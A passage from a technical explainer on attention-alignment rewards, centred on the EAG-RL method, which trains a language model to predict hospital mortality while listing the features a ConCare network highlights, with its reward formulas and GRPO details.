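# Attention-alignment rewards: training a language model to name the evidence an expert highlights

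## Why reward a model for its evidence as well as its answer

An attention-alignment reward is a training signal that rewards a language model for naming the same evidence as an expert. During training, the model answers a question about a case and lists the features of the case that it presents as important. The reward rises with the overlap between this list and the features that an expert source highlighted for the same case. The best-known version is EAG-RL (Expert-Attention Guided Reinforcement Learning), which Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built in *Toward Better EHR Reasoning in LLMs*. It predicts from hospital records whether a patient will die in hospital or be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. The "expert" in EAG-RL is ConCare, a small neural network trained on patient records, rather than a clinician. The "attention" is a list of about five features that the language model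 writes in plain text just before its answer. The score does not use the language model's internal attention weights, the numbers that govern how much each word draws on the others.

Training usually rewards a model only for its answer, and most of the case for attention-alignment rewards is based on what this leaves out.

### Paying for the answer alone

Fang and colleagues print the record of an 81-year-old woman in intensive care, with two sets of measurements from a single day. Her blood was badly acidic (pH 7.13, then 7.16, where about 7.4 is normal), her glucose had fallen from 484 to 178, her systolic blood pressure was in the mid-90s, and she was fully conscious. A language model reads the record as text, writes some reasoning, and then gives a probability of death. Before EAG-RL training, the model gave a probability of 0.25 for this woman, who died.

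Reinforcement learning improves such a model through repeated attempts. The model answers the same prompt several times, a program scores each response, and an update to the model's parameters makes the better-scoring responses more likely next time. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method that EAG-RL builds on, "better" means better than the rest of the group. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives the rule:

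advantage of a response = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of four responses about the 81-year-old predict death and two predict survival, and the reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Each correct response therefore gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. That single number scales the update for every word of the response, including its reasoning.

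A reward that depends only on the final answer is an outcome reward. EAG-RL's outcome reward rises with the probability the model gave to what actually happened, so a probability of 0.85 for this patient would get a higher reward than 0.25. Outcome rewards work very well where answers are easy to check. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rewards only for correct answers and the right output format, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek deliberately left the content of the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. Anyone who wants to reward a model for matching an expert's evidence has to address this hypothesis.

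The two correct responses may give different reasons, with one citing the acidic blood and the other citing how often the staff took readings. Both get +1, so training reinforces them equally. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) call cases like the second response "spurious successes" in *Beyond Correctness*.

Rewarding only the answer can teach a model shortcuts, which are features that predict the outcome in the training records without being part of the illness. Luck is a smaller problem, because random reasons gain no reward on average over thousands of patients, while a shortcut is rewarded consistently. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) retells a well-known example, in which a pneumonia model learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the asthmatic patients in the data did well because they had received better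 care from the start. An outcome reward computed on those records would reinforce the model's mistake.

Hospital data contain many signals that a model can use as shortcuts. *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (2026) lists treatment patterns, documentation practices and proxies for resource use among the signals that medical models exploit. For mortality prediction, *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) argues that even a correct high-risk prediction has limited clinical value if it relies on a shortcut. The shortcut may stop working at another hospital where staff keep their notes differently.

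There is also direct evidence that outcome rewards can leave a model's written reasoning with little effect on its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) used outcome rewards to train a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 puzzle-like tasks. They cut the model's reasoning short at each successive word and checked whether the probability of its final answer had already settled. If it had, the rest of the reasoning had little effect on the answer. Training improved accuracy, but on 19 of the tasks the reasoning mattered less to the answer than before. It reliably mattered more only where accuracy rose by over 50 points. The model was small and none of the tasks was medical, so the proportion probably does not carry over to patient records.

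Outcome rewards don't always fail. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, training converges on the correct intermediate steps if they are sufficiently more likely than other steps to lead to correct answers. Otherwise, it may settle on something worse. Mortality prediction seems unlikely to give the correct steps that advantage, because there are only two possible outcomes and one is often much more common. In one of the EAG-RL test sets, 183 of 200 patients survived, so a model that ignored the record and always predicted survival would be right 91.5% of the time.

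### AUROC and AUPRC

That last figure is a good reason to avoid plain accuracy. Fang and colleagues instead report two scores that depend on how a model ranks patients by risk.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A common way to compute AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) is to go down the list of patients from highest to lowest predicted risk, note at each patient who died what share of the patients so far had died, and average those shares. Random guessing scores roughly the share of patients in the dataset who died.

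Suppose two of ten patients died, and the model ranks those two first and fourth. Of the 16 pairs of one death and one survivor, the model orders 14 correctly, so the AUROC is 0.875. The share of deaths among the patients ranked so far is 1 out of 1 at the first death and 2 out of 4 at the second. The AUPRC is the average of these two shares, 0.75.

The two scores can differ widely when deaths are rare. In the test set above, 17 of the 200 patients died. Suppose a model ranked 17 survivors as most at risk, then all 17 patients who died, then everyone else. Its AUROC would be 0.91, but its AUPRC would be only 0.32, and a doctor working down the list would meet 17 false alarms before the first real case. AUPRC is therefore more informative for rare outcomes, but it has to be compared with the death rate, which is the score guessing would get. On this test set, drawn from the MIMIC-IV intensive-care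 records, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model that gave only an answer scored 0.107, against 0.085 for guessing. On records from Tongji Hospital in China, where 91 of the 200 test patients died, the same model scored 0.643, against 0.455 for guessing.

Both scores depend only on the predicted risks, so a model that ranked patients by a shortcut would score as well as one that reached the same ranking from their physiology.

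### Plausibility and faithfulness

A model's reasons must be measured separately from its answer. A rationale is the evidence or reasoning offered in support of an answer, and a model list is a short rationale. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that earlier work often confused. Plausibility is how convincing a rationale is to people or, more broadly, how well it agrees with what a human or other expert source would give. Faithfulness is how accurately a rationale reflects what determined the model's answer.

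An invented case shows the difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one. A model gives a patient a 0.85 risk of death, based almost entirely on the number of blood tests that staff ordered overnight. If the model lists "pH, glucose, blood pressure" as its evidence, a doctor will find the list plausible and misunderstand how the model made its prediction, because the list is unfaithful. If it lists "number of overnight blood tests", the doctor will find the explanation implausible, but it is faithful and more useful because it exposes the model's fault. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that situation.

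DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned the distinction into separate tests. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. For plausibility it measures the overlap between the model's passages and the human ones, in part with the same ratio that EAG-RL uses, Jaccard similarity. For faithfulness it erases text and watches the model's confidence in its original answer:

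comprehensiveness = confidence on the full input − confidence with the rationale removed

sufficiency = confidence on the full input − confidence on the rationale alone

A faithful rationale has high comprehensiveness, because removing what the model relied on should hurt. Its sufficiency should be low, which is confusing given the name: the rationale alone should be enough to keep the confidence where it was. With invented numbers for the same patient:

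| Model list | Full record | List removed | List alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pH, glucose, blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Number of overnight blood tests | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

The split also appears in real models. DeYoung and colleagues compared two ways of extracting a rationale from the same classifier. The first took the words with the highest attention weights. The second, LIME, perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. The attention rationales agreed better with the human markings on five of the seven datasets, but the LIME rationales had higher comprehensiveness on all seven.

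Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from the distinction that human judgement and human labels should stay out of any test of faithfulness, because people do not know what the model relied on. By that rule, an attention-alignment reward rewards plausibility, since it compares the model's list with an expert's and would be the same whether or not the model used anything on its list. Training on it might still improve faithfulness as a side effect, but that needs separate evidence. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) warns that resembling a human rationale may not bring good scores on the erasure tests. Those tests are not conclusive either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about measuring faithfulness, still treats such measurement as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their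 conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

### Earlier training on marked evidence

Researchers were using evidence to train classifiers well before anyone trained language models this way. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) highlighted the phrases in film reviews that justified calling each review positive or negative. They made several contrast copies of every review, each with one highlighted phrase deleted, and trained the classifier to be less confident about each copy than about the original, by a set margin. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The extra work was modest, as marking the phrases took most annotators about twice as long as giving the verdict alone.

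Ross and colleagues instead used annotations to mark what should *not* matter. Their method adds a penalty to the training objective that grows with the square of the input gradient at the marked places, which measures how much a small change there would move the prediction. They tested it on images of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 55% accuracy on the test, compared with 96% for the same network on images without patches. With the penalty on the patches, accuracy returned to the normal level. The experiment clearly shows that correcting a model's reasons can improve its answers, though the experimenters had planted the shortcut themselves and knew exactly where it was.

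More recently, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained one attention head of a text classifier to concentrate on the words that annotators had marked in hateful posts. Overlap with the annotators' words rose about fourfold compared with the plain classifier, from 0.130 to 0.539, while accuracy hardly changed (0.690 to 0.696). The erasure tests showed no clear gain in faithfulness, since sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013 but comprehensiveness worsened from 0.447 to 0.417.

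All three methods act directly on the classifier's weights, gradients or attention. An attention-alignment reward like EAG-RL's scores text that the model writes. This gives weaker control over how the model reaches its answer, since it could in principle learn to write a better list of evidence without changing that process.

EAG-RL's use of a machine as the expert also has a precedent. In *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010) repeated the film-review experiment with highlights from off-the-shelf sentiment software. Accuracy was 91.78%, compared with 91.61% with human highlights and 88.56% with none. Highlighting random sentences gave 90.00%, so nearly half of the gain from human highlights could be had without any expertise in choosing the sentences.

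## Where the expert's highlights come from

An attention-alignment reward needs an expert list for every training case. The list can come from human annotators, specialised predictive models or stronger language models. Lists from all three look much the same, with a few names such as "pH" and "glucose", but they mean different things. A clinician's list contains the findings they would cite to justify a verdict. A predictive model's list contains the features with the largest weights at some point in its computation. A language model's list contains whatever it wrote when prompted for the important features.

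| Expert source | Input | How the list comes out | Main cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | The case as a person would read it | People mark features and a rule merges their marks | Hours of skilled reading | Disagreement between annotators |
| Specialised predictive model | Numerical records, with past outcomes for training | A program ranks features by an internal weight and cuts the ranking off | Collecting the training data | Shortcuts in the data; weights that misstate a feature's influence |
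| Stronger language model | The record as text, with an instruction | The model writes a list and a program parses it | Computing time for each case | Plausible lists that had no part in the model's own answer |

### How far human annotators agree

A human annotator reads the case, gives a verdict and marks the features that support it. If several people mark the same case, someone has to merge their marks into one expert list. A majority vote keeps the features that more than half of them marked, and a union keeps every feature that anyone marked. A "soft" list records the share of annotators who marked each feature. This preserves the disagreement, but a reward that compares two sets needs a cut-off to turn the shares into a set.

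*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies these choices in hate speech detection. In one example, a hostile post about refugees and liberals, all three annotators highlighted "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists", while "illegal" and "liberal" got two votes each. Only the second annotator highlighted "culture", "refugees" and "idiot", and she or he labeled the post offensive, while the other two labeled it hate speech. The majority list therefore has six words and the union has nine. The second annotator's list shares five words with the majority list, and the two lists together contain nine distinct words, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.56. If the reward is similarity to the majority list, a model that reproduced the second annotator's highlights exactly would earn little more than half of the possible reward.

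The merging rule also affected what classifiers learned. On this post, a classifier trained on majority lists highlighted exactly the six majority words, and one trained on soft lists highlighted all nine.

The study used an English collection of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab, with three annotators per post, and a Portuguese collection of about 7,000 Instagram comments on Brazilian politicians, with two expert annotators. Agreement on the highlights, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.49 in English and 0.62 in Portuguese. The overlap between annotators' highlights was 0.35 and 0.67. The study labels both overlap figures as Portuguese, but their order suggests that 0.35 is the English one. Two lists of five features would share between two and three features at an overlap of 0.35, and four at 0.67.

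Muscato and colleagues also used the different kinds of list to retrain two existing methods, Eilertsen and colleagues' attention training and masked rationale prediction. The second method first trains a classifier to fill in hidden human highlights, then trains it on the verdicts. Two of their scores measure agreement with human highlights. IoU-F1 depends on the overlap between the model's chosen words and the human ones, much like Jaccard similarity. AUPRC, applied here to words instead of patients, is high when the model ranks the human-marked words above the rest.

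Across about ten model configurations, the correlation between IoU-F1 and AUPRC was 0.01 in English and 0.35 in Portuguese. With so few configurations, the true English correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6, so this is weak evidence that the scores are unrelated. They can disagree, however. In English, training masked rationale prediction on unions instead of majority lists raised its IoU-F1 from 0.141 to 0.495 but lowered its AUPRC from 0.745 to 0.239. A reward for overlap may therefore not improve other kinds of agreement with the same annotators.

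Hate speech is probably more subjective than blood chemistry, so clinicians might agree about a patient more closely than annotators agree about hate speech. Clinicians' time is the larger obstacle. EAG-RL's training set from MIMIC-IV has 8,750 patients. At five minutes per record, one clinician would need about 730 hours to mark them all, and having three clinicians vote on each record would triple the total.

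### How ConCare turns a record into a list

A predictive model avoids this labour because, once trained, it can process every record with almost no further effort. *ConCare* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a network designed to predict death from irregular hospital records. The meaning of a reading can depend on the patient; high blood glucose, for example, means something different in a patient with known diabetes. The network takes a table of measurements, with a row for each feature and a column for each visit, plus static data such as age, sex and long-standing diseases.

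Attention in such a network is a weighted average with learned weights. The network compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector for each item, converts the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and averages the items with those weights. ConCare does this in three stages:

1. **Over time, within each feature.** A separate small recurrent network reads the series of values for each feature, such as all the pH readings, and produces a vector for each visit. Attention averages these into one vector for the feature. Older readings tend to count for less, and the network learns how quickly each feature should fade. In data from patients with kidney failure, it learned to discount old creatinine and potassium readings quickly, and old weight and albumin readings slowly.
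2. **Across features.** All the static data together become one more vector, so a record with 17 measured features gives 18 vectors. The network rewrites each vector as a mixture of information from all 18. Several "heads" do this in parallel with different weights, and a penalty discourages them from duplicating each other.
3. **For the prediction.** The query now comes from the static data, and each of the 18 vectors supplies a key:

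score of feature i = tanh(query · key of feature i)

weight of feature i = exp(score of feature i) / sum of exp(score) over all features

The network averages the 18 vectors with these weights and converts the result into a probability of death.

The weights from the last stage are the natural basis for an expert list, since there is exactly one per feature and the prediction uses them directly. However, they don't separate features sharply. The tanh function keeps every score between −1 and 1, so no feature can have more than about 7.4 times the weight of another. With 18 features, every weight lies between about 0.008 and 0.30, and features on either side of a cut-off may have almost equal weights.

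Fang and colleagues do not say which of the three stages supplies EAG-RL's expert lists, how they combine weights from different heads or time points, if they use those, or where they cut off the ranking. The cut-off affects which features make the list. If six features had weights of 0.24, 0.20, 0.17, 0.14, 0.13 and 0.12, a top-five rule would drop only the last, while a threshold of 0.15 would keep only the first three. The printed expert list for the 81-year-old patient has five entries, as many as the language model is prompted to give, and treats age and sex as a single entry. Both details would fit a top-five cut of the final weights, although the second stage also handles the static data as one item. Readers could check this in the public code.

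Another difficulty is that attention weights have no sign. A feature can get a high weight because it suggests the patient will survive, so an expert list may mix evidence for death with evidence for survival. EAG-RL treats the language model's list slightly differently, as evidence for the outcome the model predicts.

ConCare predicts death well. On MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, it reached an AUROC of 0.870 and an AUPRC of 0.532, while the best competing method reached an AUPRC of 0.500. There is much weaker evidence that it highlights the right features. Ma and colleagues report that human experts and the medical literature confirmed their findings, but they describe no panel, procedure or rate of agreement. The findings also concern whole groups, whereas a reward needs the right features for each patient. For example, they found that the network gave glucose more attention in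 patients who died with diabetes than in those who died without it.

A more basic problem with using ConCare as the expert is that it learned which features matter solely from whether patients lived or died. It can therefore pick up the same shortcuts as a model trained on outcome rewards, and the expert lists can pass those shortcuts on to the language model. ConCare's accuracy also falls on shuffled or unfamiliar data.

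### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Fang and colleagues describe ConCare's attention as an interpretable "proxy for clinical relevance". This assumes that a high attention weight marks an important feature, which researchers have debated since 2019.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention explains the predictions of recurrent networks that read text. Their tasks included recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should give a different prediction.

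For the first test, they ranked the words by attention, by gradient (how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word) and by how much deleting the word changed the output. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. For summaries that the network classed as diabetic, the attention ranking had a tau of 0.38 with each of the other two, which means it put about 69% of word pairs in the same order as they did, where chance would give 50%. Across their datasets, the gradient and deletion rankings usually agreed much better with each other than either did with attention.

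For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights, or searched for the most different weights that left the prediction nearly unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the substitute weights on "was", but the prediction stayed at 0.01. They found such substitutes for a great many texts. In the positive diabetes cases, however, changing the weights did change the prediction. They suspect that a few telling words decide those cases.

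Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that attention weights swapped in by hand do not come from any trained network, and that one explanation can be valid even if others exist. They ran a stricter test, training complete networks to copy the original predictions with different attention. This worked on the diabetes task, where attention moved on average more than half the maximum possible distance from the original, while the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, stayed at 0.775. The original concern therefore still stood, although the substitutes were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's.

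Their best evidence for attention came from another experiment. They froze the attention weights and gave them to a simpler model that read each word without its context:

| Weights given to the simpler model | F1, diabetes | F1, anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the original network's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 |
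| From the network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original weights carried useful information about diabetes, but on the anaemia task the substitute weights did just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

This experiment is the closest to EAG-RL, which also uses one model's attention to direct another. It suggests that ConCare's lists could help a language model predict even if they poorly explain how ConCare reached its own predictions. It does not show that the listed features are medically relevant, because weights that pointed to a shortcut could also raise the F1 score.

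Jain and Wallace also suggest why attention can mislead. By the time their network applies its weights, the vector for each word already contains information from the surrounding words. In a simpler network without this mixing, the tau between attention weights and gradients on the diabetes task rose to 0.68. ConCare mixes all its features in the second stage, before the final weights. A high weight on height, which is on the expert list for the 81-year-old patient, might therefore reflect information from other features.

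### Evidence from health-record models

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the tests on tasks close to EAG-RL's: predicting readmission within 30 days and death within a year. Attention raised AUROC from 0.63 to 0.71 for readmission and from 0.74 to 0.83 for death. But the tau between attention weights and gradients was only 0.33 to 0.38. When they replaced the attention weights at prediction time with weights from a simple word-count model, AUROC fell only to 0.69 and 0.80. They call it "unwarranted" to treat such weights as explanations.

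Results on numerical records are more favourable. Feng, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Attention Be Used to Explain EHR-Based Mortality Prediction Tasks*, trained an attention-based network on 614 intensive-care stays of patients with bleeding in or around the brain. When they replaced the highest-attention features with random values, AUROC fell by 0.36, from 0.85 to roughly the level of guessing. Replacing the lowest-attention features made no difference. SHAP, a method that estimates each feature's contribution by varying the inputs, did slightly better on the same network, with a fall of 0.40. This study is probably the best support for EAG-RL's assumption, since its data and task resemble ConCare's. However, it covers only one disease and one network, and it tests whether the network used the features, not whether a doctor would.

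Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Limitations of Deep Learning Attention Mechanisms in Clinical Research*, trained four attention models to recognise diabetes in Korean health-survey data. All four predicted very well, but their attention weights matched conventional effect sizes poorly. That comparison is a little unfair, because an effect size measures each variable alone and a good model may ignore a variable that duplicates another. The repeatability result is more worrying for EAG-RL. Attention was highly consistent between training runs in the models that represented uncertainty in their weights, but ConCare has no such component, so retraining it might change the expert lists.

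Reviews of the field have mostly been cautious. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) warns against treating attention as a direct measure of a feature's contribution to a medical prediction, and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) says the dispute is unlikely to end soon. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions using attention to get faithful importance scores when other methods are designed to produce them. EAG-RL could adopt this suggestion fairly easily by ranking ConCare's features with SHAP, or by how much the predicted risk changes when each feature is replaced. The rest of the training could stay the same.

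Few studies have asked people to judge attention directly. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, chose tasks where attention does correlate with feature importance, and still concluded from experiments with human participants that it fails as an explanation. In medicine, *Multimodal spatiotemporal graph convolutional attention network for dynamic risk stratification* reports that reviewers gave the attention maps of a rehabilitation model only moderate scores for clinical relevance. Some maps highlighted unexpected features with no clear clinical justification. ConCare is also not the only model to give height high attention. In *Hierarchical embedding attention for overall survival prediction in lung cancer*, sentences that mention height and weight got high attention too. Fang and colleagues report no review of ConCare's lists by clinicians, though one would take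 fairly little work. A few doctors could mark a hundred records without seeing ConCare's choices, and researchers could then compare the doctors' agreement with ConCare to their agreement with each other.

### Asking a stronger language model

A stronger language model can supply the highlights without annotators or a training set of past outcomes. A developer sends it the record and asks it to name the five most important features, and a program matches the names in its reply to those in the record. The same prompt works on records from different hospitals, even if their features are ordered or named differently. Asking several times and taking a majority vote would remove some of the random variation.

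Voting would not remove errors that the model makes consistently. The list may also not reflect how the model assessed the patient. If the developer includes the outcome in the prompt to get better lists, the stronger model can pick features that fit a death stated in the prompt, and the weaker model is then trained to match a list written with hindsight.

Fang and colleagues preferred ConCare partly because earlier comparisons had found that language models were much worse than specialised networks at making predictions from records. Those comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, and language models have improved a lot since. But even a much better language model could produce lists that are too generic. Age, blood pressure and oxygen saturation are sensible answers for almost any patient in intensive care, so the model in training could earn a good part of the reward by learning the usual risk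 factors without reading the patient's values.

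## How EAG-RL turns the expert's list into training

EAG-RL uses ConCare's lists only to score what the language model writes. The lists never appear in a prompt, so the language model learns about them only through the reward.

Training has a warm-up stage and a reinforcement stage. In the warm-up, the language model writes several responses for each patient, and fine-tuning teaches it to imitate the best responses. In the reinforcement stage, it writes new responses and GRPO reinforces the better ones. Both stages use the same prompt and the same reward formula.

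### The prompt

The prompt contains the record as text, one line per feature, and specifies a format for the response. The model writes and answers subquestions about the patient, one at a time, until it has enough evidence. It then lists five important features and ends with a risk between 0 and 1. Fang and colleagues based the subquestions on how physicians refine a diagnosis by asking one question after another.

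Before training, the model wrote six subquestions about the 81-year-old woman. It noted the acidosis but described the changes in her diastolic blood pressure and oxygen supply as improvements. Its list was glucose, diastolic blood pressure, inspired oxygen, respiratory rate and pH. After training, it wrote eight subquestions, including one about her age and sex. Age and sex also replaced inspired oxygen and respiratory rate on its list, and its risk estimate rose from 0.25 to 0.85.

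The model writes the list before the risk. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it, so the risk can depend on the list. It doesn't have to, because the model has already processed the whole record and answered all its subquestions before it writes the list, and those may already settle the risk. A figure in the conference version of the paper by Fang and colleagues shows a sample response with the risk first, and in that order the list could not influence the risk. But the full prompt and the printed responses for the 81-year-old both put the list first, so the training runs presumably did too.

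The prompts also have flaws. Each includes a sample response about an invented patient, and the list in the mortality sample contains "septic shock" and "abnormal labs". Neither is the name of a measurement in the record, so a model that imitated the sample closely would miss matches with the expert list. The readmission prompt gives the period as two weeks in one place and 30 days in another, while the true labels use 30 days.

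### Tree search over subquestions

Reinforcement learning works poorly if the model rarely writes a response worth reinforcing. Fine-tuning on good examples first would help, but there are few written examples of clinicians reasoning through a patient's record step by step. Fang and colleagues therefore have the language model generate the examples, using Monte Carlo tree search. This method follows some paths through a branching set of choices to the end, then uses the results to decide where to look next.

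*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) had already applied tree search to language-model reasoning. On a block-stacking task, its method solved 64% of problems on average, while ordinary step-by-step prompting failed almost completely. That method searches each time the model solves a new problem. EAG-RL can use tree search only to make training examples, because its reward depends on knowing what happened to the patient.

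In EAG-RL's tree, each node is a partly written response, and each branch adds one subquestion and its answer. With three candidate subquestions at each step and a maximum depth of seven, there are over 2,000 possible paths. The search makes eight attempts, or rollouts, per patient. A rollout goes as follows:

1. Selection: the search starts from the bare prompt and moves down the tree, choosing one subquestion at each node, until it reaches a node that it has not explored.
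2. Expansion: the language model writes three candidates for the next subquestion and answers each of them, which adds three branches.
3. Simulation: the search follows the most promising candidate and repeats the process until the model gives a list and a risk.
4. Backpropagation: a program computes the reward for the finished response and uses it to update the estimated value of every subquestion on the path.

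Selection has to balance subquestions that have led to high rewards against subquestions that the search has hardly tried. It picks the one with the highest score on this formula:

selection score = estimated value + √(ln(visits to the node) / visits to the subquestion)

Suppose the search has passed through the first node six times for a patient like the 81-year-old. With invented values:

| Subquestion | Visits | Estimated value | Selection score |
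|---|---|---|---|
| What does the pH show? | 4 | −0.10 | 0.57 |
| Is the patient fully conscious? | 1 | −0.30 | 1.04 |
| Is capillary refill normal? | 1 | −0.70 | 0.64 |

The search tries the question about consciousness next, even though the question about pH has done better so far. These estimates are still rough after only eight rollouts, so the search probably helps mainly by producing varied attempts to choose the best from.

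During simulation, the "most promising" candidate is the one the language model rates most useful on a scale from 1 to 100. The rating prompt favours subquestions that raise new information, focus on abnormal values or trends, or combine several features, such as low pH with fast breathing. It penalises subquestions that repeat earlier ones or focus on "static or irrelevant features", such as height. However, ConCare's list for the 81-year-old includes height, age and sex, all of which are static. For a patient like her, the rating discourages subquestions about features that the final reward encourages the model to list. ConCare is not used in the rating and affects the search only through the reward for finished responses.

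### The reward

The reward for a finished response combines an outcome reward with the overlap between the two lists. The outcome reward starts from the probability given to the true outcome, which is the stated risk if the patient died and 1 minus the stated risk if the patient survived:

outcome reward = ln(probability given to the true outcome) + margin bonus

margin bonus = β × (probability given to the true outcome − 0.5) if that probability is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise

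The logarithm is 0 for a perfect prediction and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0, so it penalizes confident mistakes severely. The margin bonus adds reward when the prediction is on the right side of 0.5, and adds more the further the prediction is from 0.5. Fang and colleagues do not give the value of β.

With the logarithm alone, a model gets the highest expected reward by stating the risk it has grounds for, but the bonus makes exaggerating more rewarding. If β were 1 and 70% of patients with a certain kind of record died, the best risk to state for them would be about 0.81. AUROC and AUPRC would be unlikely to reveal this, because they depend only on how the model ranks patients.

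The combined reward is a weighted average:

combined reward = λ × outcome reward + (1 − λ) × Jaccard similarity

Jaccard similarity is the number of features on both lists divided by the number of distinct features across both. In the warm-up stage, λ is 0.6. Fang and colleagues use the same formula in the reinforcement stage and don't give a separate value for λ, so it is probably 0.6 there too.

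For the 81-year-old, who died, the response from before training has an outcome reward of ln(0.25) = −1.39. Its list shares two features with the expert list, out of eight distinct features in all, so the similarity is 0.25. The response from after training has an outcome reward of ln(0.85) = −0.16, plus a bonus of 0.35β. Its similarity is 0.5, if "age" and "sex" count as a single feature as they do on the expert list. Leaving out the bonus:

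before training: 0.6 × (−1.39) + 0.4 × 0.25 = −0.73

after training: 0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

Most of the improvement comes from the better prediction, which adds 0.73, while the better list adds 0.10.

### Fine-tuning on the two best responses

After eight rollouts, a program keeps the two responses with the highest combined reward. Fine-tuning then makes the language model more likely to produce these responses, token by token, given the same prompt. The model learns the format, the style of subquestion and the content of the lists together.

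The selection has no minimum standard, so the best two of a patient's eight responses become training examples even if all eight predict the wrong outcome. The reward also doesn't check the answers to the subquestions, so a response with a poor argument can qualify if its predicted risk and its list score well.

Because overlap counts towards the selection, fine-tuning already favours lists that resemble ConCare's. The expert therefore has some influence on any model that has been through the warm-up, even one later trained only with outcome rewards.

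### GRPO with the combined reward

In the reinforcement stage, the model writes eight responses to each prompt without tree search. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each response's combined reward with the average for its group, using the advantage formula from *DeepSeek-R1*. An older algorithm, PPO, estimates the expected reward with a second model about as large as the language model. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory. Fang and colleagues could train on four 48 GB graphics cards because of this saving and because they updated only a relatively small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

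Unlike an outcome reward, the combined reward separates responses that give the same risk but different lists. Here are four invented responses for the 81-year-old, again without the margin bonus:

| Risk of death | Jaccard similarity | Combined reward | Advantage | Advantage from outcome reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.10 | +1.23 | +1.00 |
| 0.85 | 0 | −0.10 | +0.73 | +1.00 |
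| 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.73 | −0.86 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0 | −0.83 | −1.11 | −1.00 |

Both accurate responses get a positive advantage, but training reinforces the one with the matching list more strongly. The advantage applies to every token in the response, so a good list also reinforces the subquestions before it and the risk after it.

This can backfire when every response in a group gives the same wrong answer. Suppose all four responses put her risk at 0.25, and their similarities are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Their outcome rewards are identical, so only the lists affect the advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight of 0.4, so the response with the best list gets an advantage of +1.41, and training makes that whole response more likely, including the wrong risk. With outcome rewards alone, all the advantages would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group. Groups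 in which every risk is identical may be rare, but the lists also strongly affect the advantages when the risks are merely close.

*DeepSeekMath*'s version of GRPO includes a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a fixed earlier copy of itself. Fang and colleagues' objective has no such penalty. Omitting it is fairly common in training for reasoning. *DAPO* (2025), which presents a variant of GRPO for mathematics, drops it on the ground that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point. As a result, nothing in EAG-RL's objective directly keeps the subquestions close to the model's original prose.

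### A looser limit for uncertain lists

A trainer can update the model several times with the same batch of responses. To stop these updates from going too far, GRPO tracks a ratio for each token:

ratio = token's probability now / token's probability when the model wrote the response

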